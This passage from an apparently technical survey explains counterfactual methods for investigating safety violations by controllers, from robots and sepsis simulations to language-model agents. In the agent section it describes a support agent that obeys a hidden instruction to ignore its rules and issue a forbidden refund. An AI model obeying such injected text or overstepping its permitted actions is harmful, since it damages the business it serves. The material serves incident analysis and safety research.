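2. Search backwards from these for up to k steps, and collect every state from which the system can reach one of them.
3. Keep the transitions between the collected states, and all transitions in the exempt steps at the end of the record.
4. Delete states that the system can't reach, states with no way out, and any action that might lead outside the remaining states.

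A standard backward calculation then finds the policy with the highest average reward that changes at most m of the recorded actions.

Kazemi and colleagues tested the algorithm on a four-by-four grid, an epidemic model, and the sepsis simulation. The table shows how many states remained. States at different time steps count separately, so the full grid has 192 states instead of 16.

| System | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 6 | k = 7 | No constraint |
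|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 12 | 15 | 15 | 147 | 192 |
| Epidemic | 8 | 43 | 157 | 210 | 19,355 |
| Sepsis | 11 | 14 | 3,477 | 4,055 | 6,996 |

In the grid, the recorded path had 11 steps, and the agent fell into a dangerous square at step 3 and stayed there. No policy did better than this path for k up to 6. From k = 7, the agent could reach the goal and achieve the highest possible value.

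The exemption at the end of the record probably explains this jump. After the fall, the only next state in the log is the dangerous square, so the record influences an alternative run only if that run might also move there. With k = 7, the exemption covers step 4 onwards, which is almost everything after the fall. An investigator can avoid this problem by ending the record at the violation, since later steps contain no useful information about how to prevent it.

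The epidemic results have a similar weakness. The state consists of the numbers of susceptible people, infected people and remaining vaccines. The observed policy never vaccinated anyone during the seven recorded steps, so every recorded state has 20 vaccines. After a single vaccination, the alternative run has at most 19 from then on, so it no longer has any possible next state in common with the record. A policy can therefore vaccinate only during the exempt steps. Larger values of k reduced infections, but mainly because they allowed vaccination to start earlier. With k = 8 the constraint no longer applied, and the best policy stopped the epidemic at the first step by vaccinating the only infected person.

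The sepsis simulation shows the trade-off more clearly. For a patient who was still in hospital when the record ended, the best policy was available with k = 3. For a patient who died, any real improvement required a much higher k. The first few treatments largely determine whether a patient survives, and changing them leads to states far from the recorded ones. Kazemi and colleagues conclude that improving the outcome unavoidably weakens the link to the record.

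The definition also doesn't measure how strong the influence is. Suppose the recorded action leads to state r with probability 0.99 and to state x with probability 0.01, and the log contains r. The alternative action leads to x or y with equal probability. Because x is possible under both actions, the record counts as influential, yet the Gumbel-max model lowers the probability of x only from 0.5 to 0.495.

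An investigator usually has a particular repair to assess, so she can't choose a policy that stays near the record. But she can still make the same comparison and report how much the counterfactual probabilities differ from the ordinary ones at each step of the alternative run. If the repair avoids the violation with probability 0.9 but the two sets of probabilities match from the third step on, most of that 0.9 is a forecast for runs in general.

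### How small errors grow

When the inferred noise does still affect the alternative path, accuracy becomes the main concern. An error of 0.001 that doubles at each step reaches 1.024 after ten steps. A sensor ten times as accurate would delay this by only about three steps, because three doublings multiply an error by eight. In the robot's equation, by contrast, an error in the starting position stays the same size as long as the actions are fixed.

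Errors in the model's parameters are harder to notice. Suppose the true equation is

Sₜ₊₁ = 2Sₜ + Aₜ + Uₜ,

but the investigator has estimated the factor as 2.01. Like any wrong equation, hers still reproduces the recorded run perfectly. Now she increases the first action by 0.1 and leaves the others unchanged. After the first step, the alternative run is 0.1 away from the record. Ten steps later, the true distance is 0.1 × 2¹⁰ = 102.4, but she calculates 0.1 × 2.01¹⁰ = 107.6. Her path is wrong by 5.2.

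At each step, her model adds a new error equal to 0.01 times the distance between the alternative and recorded states. This distance is zero on the recorded path, so the mistake has no effect until the alternative run leaves that path.

### An experiment with chaotic systems

Aalaila, Großmann and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in simulations in *When Counterfactual Reasoning Fails*. Two of their systems, the Lorenz system (a simplified model of air circulation with three variables) and the Rössler system (a simpler set of three equations), are chaotic, which means tiny differences in the starting state lead to very different paths. For comparison, they used logistic growth, in which a population grows quickly at first and then levels off.

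Aalaila and colleagues added random disturbances to the state at each step and random errors to each measurement, at four combinations of noise levels. They then estimated the states and parameters from only the noisy measurements and the form of the equations, using a *nested particle filter*. The filter starts with 200 guesses for the parameters and 200 guesses for the state under each of them. At every step, it moves the guesses forward with the equations and gives more weight to those that fit the new measurement. A second pass runs backwards through the record so that later measurements can correct earlier estimates. The inferred noise is the difference between each estimated state and the state the equations predict from the previous estimate.

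They then changed the initial state, increasing the first variable from 1 to 1.0001 in the two chaotic systems and doubling the starting population from 10 to 20 for logistic growth. They calculated the alternative paths with the true parameters, with the best estimates, and with parameters drawn at random from the filter's range of plausible values.

| Parameters used for the Lorenz system | Step at which the paths clearly diverged from the reference |
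|---|---|
| True values | about 500 |
| Best estimates | about 300 |
| Random draws from the plausible range | about 10 |

The Rössler system also showed large errors. In the logistic model, the paths stayed close to the reference and levelled off by about step 1,000, although the random draws produced a wider spread. The estimates of the recorded path were accurate throughout, even for the chaotic systems. Aalaila and colleagues conclude that accurately reconstructing what happened does not guarantee an accurate counterfactual.

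That conclusion is sound, but the step numbers exaggerate the problem because the reference path contains no disturbances. A true counterfactual would repeat the disturbances of the recorded run. In a chaotic system, a path with disturbances soon separates from one without them, even if the investigator has inferred every disturbance perfectly. Aalaila and colleagues generated the disturbances themselves, so they could have included them in the reference path.

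Each set of parameters in the filter comes with its own noise values, and together they reproduce one estimated version of the record. Aalaila and colleagues instead averaged the noise over all the guesses and drew it independently of the parameters. Parameters and noise combined this way would generally not reproduce the record even from the original starting point, which probably explains some of the divergence at step 10. An investigator can avoid this by keeping each set of parameters with its own noise.

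These experiments had no controller, so they didn't test a change of policy. They also didn't test a safety requirement, which may be much easier to assess than an exact path.

### When the verdict survives an inaccurate path

To decide whether a policy avoids a violation, the investigator only needs to know which side of a boundary the system ends up on. The robot, for example, is safe as long as at least one of its two coordinates stays below its threshold, so its margin is the larger of the two shortfalls. The table shows the margins for three of the earlier alternatives. The last column assumes similar margins in a longer run, where an initial error of 0.001 in each coordinate doubles at every step.

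| Final position | Margin | Steps for which the error stays within the margin |
|---|---|---|
| [0.9, 1.4] | 0.6 | 9 |
| [1.3, 1.6] | 0.4 | 8 |
| [0.95, 4.1] | 0.05 | 5 |

A margin twelve times as wide provides only four more steps. Wide margins help much more if the errors can't grow beyond a certain size. The paths of the Lorenz system are unpredictable but stay within a limited region, so a requirement whose limit lies far outside that region holds on all of them. But no one can predict whether the system will meet a requirement to be in a particular half of the region at step 600.

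Feedback can also keep errors small. If a policy halves any deviation at each step and every step adds a new error of 0.01, the total never exceeds 0.02, however long the run lasts. But a learned policy may make errors grow. *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) measured how small deviations changed over time in simulated walking and running bodies under policies trained by deep reinforcement learning. In four of the more complex tasks, including Walker Walk and Cheetah Run, the deviations grew exponentially under every training method tested. In some other tasks, the paths came back together. The investigator therefore has to measure whether deviations grow or shrink under the alternative policy, since that policy controls the run she is computing.

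A policy with sharp thresholds can magnify an error within a single step, even in a system that isn't chaotic. The earlier robot policy climbs by [0, 0.5] when the second coordinate is 1.499 but retreats by [−0.4, −0.2] when it is 1.501. An error of 0.002 in the state can therefore shift the robot's next position by 0.4 in one coordinate and 0.7 in the other. The investigator should check how close the alternative run comes to these thresholds as well as to the unsafe region.

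In a chaotic system, even a reliable finding that a new policy would have avoided the violation may be weak evidence that the policy is safer. Suppose that 2 per cent of runs end in a violation, and that tiny differences at the start decide which ones. After almost any change at the start, the system follows an unrelated path and stays safe with a probability of about 0.98. A new policy that avoids the recorded violation with probability 0.98 may therefore be no better than the old one. To check, an analyst can rerun the observed policy from starting points that differ from the original by 0.0001. If those runs avoid the violation just as often, the avoidance should not be attributed to the new policy.

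### What this means for the switching time

The alternative run begins with any error in the logged state at the switch. A later switch leaves less time for errors to grow and keeps the run closer to the record. If the log is accurate to 0.001, errors double at every step, and the margin is 0.4, then a single computed path can support a verdict for switches up to eight steps before the violation. Errors in the inferred noise and the parameters reduce that limit further.

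A late switch may leave too little time to prevent the violation, as in the sepsis simulation, where the first few treatments matter most. Switching late also changes the counterfactual question, so the investigator shouldn't choose a late switch just because the calculation is more reliable.

She can still test how early the switch can be before the log no longer supports a firm answer. For each switching time, she runs the alternative policy with many sets of parameters, states and noise that fit the log, and records how often it avoids the violation. Suppose every run is safe when the switch comes at most eight steps before the violation, but the share of safe runs falls towards the re-simulation result for earlier switches. She can then give a firm answer about a backup controller that takes over in the last eight steps. For a controller installed before the run, she can only report a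 probability, and should add that it would be much the same without the log.

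## Which decision did the violation turn on?

Knowing for certain that another policy would have avoided the violation does not explain why the violation happened, because a new policy changes many decisions at once. In the robot example, the alternative policy made a gentler first climb, [0, 0.5], and retreated slightly at the third step, [−0.4, −0.2]. An engineer who wants to repair the observed policy needs to know whether avoiding the violation required both changes or only one.

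She can find out by changing one decision at a time and keeping the noise inferred from the record.

| Action changed | Final position | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| none | [1.3, 2.1] | yes |
| first, to [0, 0.5] | [1.3, 1.6] | no |
| third, to [−0.4, −0.2] | [0.9, 1.9] | no |
| both | [0.9, 1.4] | no |
| first, to [0, 0.95] | [1.3, 2.05] | yes |

Either change would have been enough, so the recorded first and third actions are both *but-for causes*. A but-for cause is a decision without which the violation would not have occurred, if everything independent of that decision had stayed the same. The second action is also one, since replacing [1, 1] with [0.5, 1] would have taken the robot to [0.8, 2.1]. The violation may therefore not be attributable to any single decision.

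A but-for claim must also specify the alternative action. The robot ended 0.1 above the second threshold, so a first climb of 0.95 instead of 1 would not have prevented the violation, but a climb of 0.5 would have.

### Later decisions may react

The table keeps the other actions as recorded, but a controller that reads the state may respond to the change. Suppose the observed policy chose [1, 1] at the second step because it was steering from [0.1, 0.5] towards [1.1, 1.5]. After a gentler first climb, the robot would have been at [0.1, 0], and the policy would have chosen [1, 1.5] to reach the same point. The second gust would then have carried the robot to [0.8, 1.75] and the third to [1.3, 2.1], as in the record.

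With this policy, the first climb is not a but-for cause. The second action depends on the first, so the investigator has to let it change when the first climb is softened, and the new second action cancels the improvement. This is useful to an engineer, because a patch that only softens the first climb will not work. Still, the first climb seems to have contributed to the violation, since half a unit of the robot's final height came from it.

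*Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) retells an example of this difficulty from philosophy. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have shattered it a moment later, so her throw fails the but-for test even though her rock broke the bottle.

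### Two decisions that each suffice

The but-for test can also fail for every decision in a run. In another run with the same three gusts, the controller could choose a steep climb of 1.5 or a gentle one of 0.5 at each of the first two steps, with the same sideways movement as before. It chose the steep climb both times. The motor was off at the last step.

| First climb | Second climb | Final position | Violation |
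|---|---|---|---|
| steep | steep | [1.3, 3.1] | yes |
| gentle | steep | [1.3, 2.1] | yes |
| steep | gentle | [1.3, 2.1] | yes |
| gentle | gentle | [1.3, 1.1] | no |

Any one of the steep climbs is enough to cause the violation, so changing only one of them does not prevent it. An investigator who tested the decisions one at a time would find no cause, even though a policy that always climbed gently would have avoided the violation.

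Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a broader definition, the *actual cause*, for such cases. In the form given by Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour (2024), in *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality using Abstraction-Refinement*, a decision is an actual cause of a violation under three conditions:

1. The decision and the violation both happened.
2. The investigator can hold some other variables fixed, at their recorded values or at different ones, so that changing the decision avoids the violation. With those variables still fixed, the original decision must bring the violation back, even if any of the remaining variables also keep their recorded values.
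3. No smaller part of the decision meets these conditions.

To test the first steep climb, the investigator holds the second at "gentle". A steep first climb then leads to the violation and a gentle one does not, so the first climb is an actual cause. By the same argument, so is the second. For the policy that corrects its course, she holds the second action at its recorded value, [1, 1]. A first climb of 0.5 then leaves the robot safe at [1.3, 1.6], so the original first climb is an actual cause there too.

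The definition can count decisions that barely mattered as actual causes, especially in a system where actions add up. In the original run, even the choice to climb 1 instead of 0.95 on the first move qualifies. If the investigator holds the second climb at 0.92, the robot's final height is 2.02 with a first climb of 1 and 1.97 with a first climb of 0.95.

A common way to rank these decisions is by their *degree of responsibility*, a measure introduced by Hana Chockler and Halpern. Elimelech and colleagues use a version that equals 1 divided by the size of the smallest set of decisions that includes the one being ranked and meets two conditions: changing the whole set alters the outcome, and changing only part of it does not. A but-for cause has responsibility 1. Each of the two steep climbs has responsibility 1/2, because avoiding the violation means changing both.

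### The closest sequence that avoids the violation

Testing combinations by hand soon becomes impractical. A run of ten steps with four possible actions at each step has 30 ways to change one action, 405 to change two and 3,240 to change three. For systems with discrete states, *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* replaces these tests with a single optimisation that finds the policy with the highest average total reward in the counterfactual MDP, among all policies that change at most k of the recorded actions. If a safe run earns 1 and a violation earns 0, that average is the probability of avoiding the violation.

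The solution is a policy rather than a fixed list of actions because abduction leaves some uncertainty about which states the alternative run would have reached. The best change at step five may depend on the state reached at step four. The limit of k changes applies to every possible run.

The algorithm works backwards from the end of the record. Let h(s, r, c) be the best average reward obtainable from state s with r steps and c changes left. At each step there are two options. One is to keep the recorded action aₜ and all c changes:

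R(s, aₜ) + Σ Pₜ(s′ | s, aₜ) h(s′, r − 1, c)

The other is to take a different action a and use up one change:

R(s, a) + Σ Pₜ(s′ | s, a) h(s′, r − 1, c − 1)

Here R is the reward, and Pₜ is the counterfactual transition probability from the Gumbel-max model. The value h(s, r, c) is the larger of the first expression and the maximum of the second over all other actions. When c is 0, h(s, r, c) equals the first expression.

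In the two-press record of the light, the switch stuck at the first press, and the second press turned the light off. If one change is allowed, the algorithm keeps the first press and replaces the second with doing nothing, which avoids the violation with probability 8/9. The inferred noise keeps the light on at the first step whatever the controller does, so changing that press would not help. It would also use up the only change, so the controller would have to press at the second step and the light would go off.

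The earlier alternative policy, which presses only when the light is off, changed both presses and also reached 8/9, but all of its improvement came from changing the second press.

With T steps, n states, m actions and k changes, the computation grows in proportion to T × k × m × n², far more slowly than the number of possible sequences. The result is the best any policy with k changes can achieve, provided the Gumbel-max model is right. The researchers tried the method on synthetic data and on records of cognitive behavioural therapy, where the results illustrate the method but cannot validate its answers.

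Continuous states are harder because the algorithm has no finite list of states to work through. Different action sequences usually lead to different states, so a value calculated for one can't be reused for another. With ten steps, 25 possible actions and up to three changes, there are about 1.7 million sequences. *Strategic and counterfactual reasoning in AI-assisted decision making* (Tsirtsis, 2025) uses bijective models, in which abduction is exact, together with the standard A* search algorithm. A* calculates an optimistic estimate of the final reward for each partial sequence and extends the one with the highest estimate first. It doesn't need to finish any sequence whose estimate is below a result already found.

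An optimistic estimate requires some limit on how fast the reward can change between neighbouring states. *ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) lists this as a restriction of the continuous method. The restriction matters particularly for safety requirements, because a reward of 1 for safe states and 0 for unsafe ones violates this limit at the boundary of the forbidden region. An investigator could instead use a graded reward, such as the distance to that region, but the sequence with the largest distance may not be the one most likely to avoid the violation.

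A search for the best sequence also returns only one answer. For the robot with one change allowed, it could report either the first action or the third, and a reader might assume the other was harmless. Gajcin and Dusparic's algorithm looks for a varied set of sequences. It uses an evolutionary search to change the last few actions before a failure, balancing several aims, including keeping the changes few, small and close to the failure.

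It also tests every candidate in two ways. In one of Gajcin and Dusparic's examples, a plant has died and the candidate is to water it more at the start. The algorithm checks whether the plant would have survived in the original episode's weather (the counterfactual), then simulates other weather and records how often it survives (re-simulation). It reports the two results side by side. The counterfactual needs no abduction because Gajcin and Dusparic assume access to the simulator and its random values. Using both tests would expose a repair like the robot's fifth action sequence, which avoided the recorded violation but was the riskiest on average.

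### Comparing runs of learned controllers

Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour search for causes in a large collection of recorded runs and do not compute new runs. Given a failed run, their method looks for a successful run under the same conditions but with a different decision. It then checks that the original decision led to failure in all sufficiently similar runs. They leave out Halpern and Pearl's third condition.

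Two of the paper's three case studies involve neural networks. In one of them, Mountain Car, a car in a valley has 100 steps to reach the top of a hill, and its engine can push left, push right or do nothing. The runs came from 47 networks. In one failed run, the car accelerated to the right straight away and never reached the top. In the matching successful run, it first went left, which gave it the momentum for the climb. The method identifies the first push to the right as the cause of the failure.

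Researchers trained more than 570 networks for Lunar Lander, a task in which a simulated spacecraft has to touch down on a pad. In two runs, the spacecraft had drifted left of the pad, to a horizontal position of −0.32. One network then fired the main engine, and its spacecraft came down at −0.36, off the pad. The other fired the left engine, and its spacecraft moved back to the right and landed at −0.02. The decision to fire the main engine caused the first spacecraft to miss the pad.

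The third study used a simulated F-16 whose controller plans ahead with a model of the aircraft rather than using a neural network. In one run, the aircraft climbed too aggressively, then overcorrected until the angle between the wing and the airflow reached −17 degrees, below the limit of −15. In a successful run from the same altitude and speed, the controller used no throttle at the first step, compared with 0.64 in the failed run. Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour call this difference sufficient evidence that the initial decision was the actual cause.

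That conclusion is too strong because the two runs differ in more than their first decision. At the second step, the failed run used full throttle and an elevator setting of −25, while the successful one used no throttle and −12, so later decisions may have made the difference. Mountain Car has the same problem. A network that always reacts to the same state in the same way cannot produce both runs, so the success must come from another network, whose later decisions may also be better. To isolate the first decision, the researchers could make the failing network push left once and then let it continue by itself.

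The method does not infer noise. In Mountain Car this makes no difference, because the starting position, starting speed and gravity fix everything except the car's actions. For the lander, matching runs share settings for wind, gravity and turbulence but may still have different gusts, so part of the difference between two landings could be luck.

The experiments mainly measured speed. Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour save time by looking for the failed and successful runs in a small sample, which they enlarge if necessary. When checking the remaining runs, they merge nearly identical states and separate them again if the merging produces a false counterexample. With these shortcuts, the program handled 80,000 Lunar Lander runs in under 250 seconds. A general-purpose logic solver without them exceeded its limit of 1,200 seconds at 20,000 runs. Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour prove that any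 cause found with the shortcuts is also a cause in the full collection, though the search may never finish. The proof does not cover unrecorded runs.

### When several controllers were involved

After a collision between vehicles, the investigator may need to know whose decision mattered. In *Who is Responsible?*, Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) answer this by comparing groups of controllers, or *coalitions*. For each step of the recorded run, they return to the recorded state and let the coalition's members choose the safest available actions, while the other controllers repeat their recorded actions. From the next step on, all controllers follow the safest joint policy. Niu and colleagues calculate the remaining risk of a violation for each step and add up these risks.

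They then divide the responsibility using the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory, and scale the results so that the shares add up to 1. The controllers join the coalition one after another, and each controller's Shapley value is the amount by which it reduces the risk when it joins, averaged over all possible orders.

The three test cases are based on crash types from the US road safety agency. In one, a car making a U-turn collides with an oncoming motorcycle, and either vehicle could have prevented the collision by stopping. The second column of this table shows the risk at the decisive step, and the third shows a hypothetical case in which both vehicles would have had to stop to prevent it.

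| Who acts safely | Risk if either can prevent the crash | Risk if both must act |
|---|---|---|
| nobody | 1 | 1 |
| car only | 0 | 1 |
| motorcycle only | 0 | 1 |
| both | 0 | 0 |

If either can prevent the crash alone, whoever joins first removes the entire risk and the other adds nothing. Each joins first in half the orders, so each gets a share of 0.5, as Niu and colleagues report. If both must act to prevent the crash, whoever joins second removes the entire risk, and each share is again 0.5. The shares are therefore the same whether each decision was a but-for cause of the crash or each was sufficient for it on its own.

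For large groups, Niu and colleagues save time by first discarding every controller that could not have noticeably reduced the risk by changing its own action while the others kept theirs. This but-for test makes the second situation worse, because if both vehicles had to act, it would discard both.

In the other two cases, one vehicle received the whole share. A car that hit a pedestrian could have stopped regardless of what the car beside it did, and a car joining a motorway could have waited for the truck already on it. These results are sensible, but the cases are simple enough that most people would reach the same verdict without a calculation.

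Scaling the shares to sum to 1 also hides how much each driver could have reduced the risk. A driver who could have reduced it from 1 to 0.99 receives the full share if nobody else could have reduced it at all, so the investigator should report the unscaled reduction as well. Because the method assumes perfect driving from the next step on, a reckless move gets no share if the other drivers could still have avoided the violation, even if they didn't.

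Niu and colleagues take the states and actions from the record but calculate the risk from the ordinary transition probabilities, without conditioning on inferred noise. This amounts to re-simulating from each recorded state. In their tests every manoeuvre succeeded with certainty, so there was no noise to infer. When transitions are random, conditioning on the noise can give a different result. For the cart on the slippery floor, early and late braking have the same ordinary risk, so their method would find that braking early does not reduce the risk, even though it might well have avoided the recorded violation.

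### What would have had to differ in the surroundings?

The circumstances can also explain a violation. Elimelech and colleagues studied a simulated car whose neural network uses a laser scanner to steer around obstacles. They explain a crash by the obstacles rather than the network's decisions. Their explanation is a smallest set of obstacles that reproduces the crash when all the others are removed. The set can include only obstacles that the scanner detected, and the car must hit the same obstacle as before.

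They assume that the track and obstacles are the only source of variation, so rerunning the simulator with some obstacles removed gives the exact counterfactual without abduction. On a real track, sensor errors and changing grip would add noise that they would have to infer and hold fixed.

The search is difficult because each additional obstacle doubles the number of combinations. Elimelech and colleagues compared an exhaustive search with one that starts with the obstacles it estimates to be most responsible. It makes these estimates from 200 runs in which obstacles are removed at random. They tested both searches on 32 crashes, eight for each number of obstacles. The table shows medians.

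| Obstacles on the track | Obstacles in the explanation | Runs, exhaustive search | Runs, guided search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 64 | 237 |
| 9 | 2.5 | 192 | 342 |
| 12 | 3 | 1,024 | 335 |
| 15 | 3 | 1,152 | 399 |

The guided search found equally small explanations in all cases, but it saved effort only with 12 or more obstacles. It also needed a final step to remove unnecessary obstacles from each explanation. Without that step, the median explanation contained 7.5 obstacles when there were 15 in total.

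These explanations help engineers reproduce a crash, but not necessarily prevent it. In the follow-up paper, *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026) describe a crash that obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to reproduce. Removing obstacle 3 does not prevent it, because obstacles 1, 5 and 6 are also enough. They therefore search for a *necessary explanation*, a smallest set of obstacles whose removal changes the outcome. Obstacles 1 and 3 together form one, as do the robot's two steep climbs. Removing obstacle 6, which the car hit, would also prevent this particular crash, but they set that answer aside as uninteresting.

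Yaacov and colleagues tested this on 1,500 crashes in two driving simulators, with 15 to 19 obstacles each. They then used the necessary explanations to find small shifts in the obstacles' positions that would have let the car pass. In the harder simulator, this approach succeeded more often than random shifts or an earlier method that learns a model of the car's behaviour. The shifts were also smaller in nearly every setting.

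Under this definition, the outcome has changed if the car no longer fails in the same way, so a set of obstacles can qualify even if the car then hits a different obstacle. If the requirement is that the car hits nothing, the investigator also has to check that the new run is safe.

A *backtracking counterfactual* is a more general way to ask about circumstances. It leaves every equation in place, including the policy, and identifies background conditions that would have led to another outcome. In *Transporting the Past*, Liu, Fatemi and Sra (2026) look for the smallest change in these conditions, measured as the squared distance between the original and new noise values. When abduction leaves several noise values possible, they move each one to the nearest value that produces the desired outcome.

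Suppose the robot would have chosen the same three actions in slightly different wind. It ended 0.1 above the second threshold and 0.3 past the first, so the easiest way to avoid the violation is for it to end lower. The smallest change to the wind that achieves this reduces the upward part of each gust by just over 0.033. An engineer can learn from this that the run was very close to safe, but not whether any decision was wrong. The answer also depends on how she measures distance, which Liu and colleagues describe as a modelling choice.

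Confusing the two kinds of counterfactual can reverse the answer. In Liu and colleagues' example, one stop signal halts two production lines. Whether line B would have kept running if line A had depends on why line A kept running. If someone had overridden line A by hand, the signal would still have halted line B, but if there had been no signal, both lines would have kept running.

The same ambiguity arises when someone asks what would have happened if an automated car had braked. An intervention makes the car brake but leaves the road as it was. With backtracking, we assume the car braked because something was in its way, which the driver behind might also have seen. An investigator judging the decision not to brake needs the intervention, because backtracking would mean judging it on a road where there was a reason to brake.

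## How does the procedure apply to agents built on language models?

In the examples so far, the controller's action was a displacement, a treatment or a choice from a short list. A *language-model agent* acts by producing text. The software around the model turns some of that text into commands, called *tool calls*, and returns the results to the model as more text. Such an agent can search the web, edit files or pay out money, so it can break a safety requirement.

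*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a customer-support agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. The company wants to know whether different instructions or a different model would have prevented the refund. The causal model has the same parts as the robot's, but some are harder to recover.

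| Part | In the support agent | Can the investigator recover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | the model, its instructions and its sampling settings | yes, if the company kept that version |
| State | the text the model has received, and the condition of the order database and other outside systems | the text yes, the rest only from a snapshot |
| Action | a message or a tool call | yes, from the log |
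| Token noise | the random draws that selected each piece of text | yes, if logged; otherwise she can infer a range |
| Environment noise | tool failures, the customer's next message, changes to websites | usually not |

Environment noise matters most in judging whether another policy would have avoided the violation, because the customer, the tools and the websites are the circumstances that policy would have faced. Token noise is part of how the policy makes its choices, and Buesing and colleagues redraw such noise for a new policy. Keeping the original token noise is useful when the alternative is the same model with different instructions, because the investigator can then see what the wording alone changed. It is less useful for a different model, which may split text into different tokens, so that the old noise values no longer correspond to its choices.

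### Replaying the token noise

At each position, a language model calculates a probability for every *token* (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary, and a program called the sampler draws one at random. In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) implement the sampler as a Gumbel-max model. The causal model then correctly describes the program, and the log can contain the noise itself.

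In their example, a model's output gives its favourite colour as blue and describes blue as the colour of the sea. They change "blue" to "purple" and let the model continue from there. With fresh noise, the new text is a thank-you to the user and the same question in return. With the recorded noise, the new text describes purple as the colour of lavender, so the answer keeps its original form.

Storing all the noise would take a lot of space, because a reply of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 uses 100 million noise values. Chatzi and colleagues instead save the state of the random number generator at each position, which takes 16 integers in the software they mention, and regenerate the values as needed. Restarting from the original seed would match the noise values to the wrong positions, because the edited text already contains part of the answer.

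Common sampling settings weaken the link between the two texts. Many systems use *top-k* sampling, which allows only the k most likely tokens, or *top-p* sampling, which allows the most likely tokens up to a total probability p. For example, if an agent can continue with "refund", "ask" or "refuse", top-k sampling with k = 2 allows only the two most likely options. Chatzi and colleagues point out that counterfactual stability is no longer guaranteed under either setting.

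| | Refund | Ask | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| New instructions | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.4 |

The agent originally drew "ask". The new instructions make "ask" more likely and halve the probability of "refund", so stability would rule out a change from "ask" to "refund". But "ask" is now the third most likely action, and the sampler now excludes it. The agent must refund or refuse, and for some noise values it refunds.

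If the log contains only the text, the investigator can infer noise that fits it, as for any discrete transition. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* does this token by token. Many noise values fit the same text, so the investigator gets a range of counterfactual texts. She also needs the model's probabilities at every position, which companies often do not disclose. The paper uses the method to test edits to a model's internals, including edits meant to change only one thing, such as the gender of the person described. With the noise held fixed, these edits also changed unrelated parts of the text.

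*Gumbel Machine* (2026) applies noise replay to student writing. It changes the target score in the prompt and replays the noise to get an answer of different quality that still resembles the original.

### The same token can mean something else

Token noise is tied to a position in the text rather than to the content. If the new instructions make the agent begin with one extra word, every later word shifts by one position and is sampled with the noise recorded for the word that originally followed it. The agent may then reach a different decision even though the extra word made no substantive difference.

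Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, describe a related problem in a text adventure. An agent meets a bear and can face it (option 1), hide (option 2) or run away (option 3). It answers "2". The investigator asks what it would have done if it had met a lion, where option 2 is to face the lion and the other two options are cautious. Replaying the token noise favours the token "2" again, so the agent's cautious choice with the bear is treated as evidence that it would have been reckless with the lion.

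Their remedy is to infer noise for the meaning of the action instead of its tokens. They add a variable Y, the *abstraction*, which describes the action in terms that apply in both situations, such as "cautious" or "courageous". The procedure has three steps:

1. Infer the noise behind the observed value of Y, treating everything between the situation and that value as one random mechanism.
2. Use this noise to calculate the probability of each value of Y in the new situation.
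3. Convert these values back into actions. Among actions with the same meaning, the ordinary probabilities decide.

To calculate the difference with invented numbers, suppose the agent chooses options 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 when it meets the bear. The table gives the results for the lion.

| Option | Meaning with the lion | Ordinary probability | With token noise | With the abstraction |
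|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cautious | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.375 |
| 2 | face the lion | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| 3 | cautious | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.375 |

The token column comes from the Gumbel-max model, and the last column assumes binary monotonicity. The agent is cautious with probability 0.8 when it meets the bear and 0.6 when it meets the lion, so an agent that was cautious with the bear would also be cautious with the lion with probability 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. The two cautious options share this probability equally.

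The method needs only samples from the language model, not its internal probabilities. It needs many samples, which Pona and colleagues consider its main limitation. They first tried it on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text games whose scenes carry labels for harm, dishonesty and similar behaviour. They present the games only as illustrations. In one scene, the agent had picked an option that caused physical harm. In the new scene, the abstract method made other harmful options more likely, while the token method favoured the option with the same number as the one picked earlier. The new scene had one more option than the old one, and no noise value existed for the extra option's token, so they had to fill in a zero.

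Two larger tests measured how often the meaning changed between the original text and the counterfactual one. The first altered a model's internals so that it would write about women instead of men, and checked whether the person's profession stayed the same in 250 short biographies. The second replaced the last token of the prompt for a Reddit comment and checked whether the emotion stayed the same. The categories either came from a fixed list or were found by another language model.

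| Text | Model | Source of the categories | Meaning changed, abstract method | Meaning changed, token method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | GPT-2 XL | fixed list | 4% | 40% |
| Biographies | GPT-2 XL | another model | 12% | 38% |
| Comments | GPT-2 XL | fixed list | 2% | 32% |
| Comments | Llama 3.2 1B | fixed list | 5% | 37% |
| Comments | GPT-2 XL | another model | 27% | 54% |
| Comments | Llama 3.2 1B | another model | 41% | 67% |

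These results confirm that the method preserves the chosen category, as it was built to do. They don't show that its counterfactuals are correct, because nobody knows what the correct text would have been.

A safety verdict depends heavily on the choice of category. Suppose the support agent issues a forbidden refund in 30 per cent of such cases under the old instructions and in 20 per cent under the new ones, and it has just issued one under the old instructions. If the abstraction is "forbidden refund or not", binary monotonicity implies a probability of 1/3 that the new instructions would have avoided it. If the abstraction is the politeness of the reply, and politeness is unrelated to refunds, the record has no bearing on the refund and the probability is 0.8. Both abstractions are consistent with all the frequencies. The modeller faced the same kind of choice with the light, between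 "On and Off" and "change and no change".

### Changing the operator's request

Unlike these methods, the one in *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone, 2026) accounts for the environment, in this case a mobile phone network that an agent configures. An operator writes a request in plain language, the agent turns it into a configuration, the network returns measurements of speed and delay, and the agent summarises them in a report. Afterwards, the operator wonders what would have happened if she had asked for something else.

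The paper lists five steps, which match the three steps of the general procedure:

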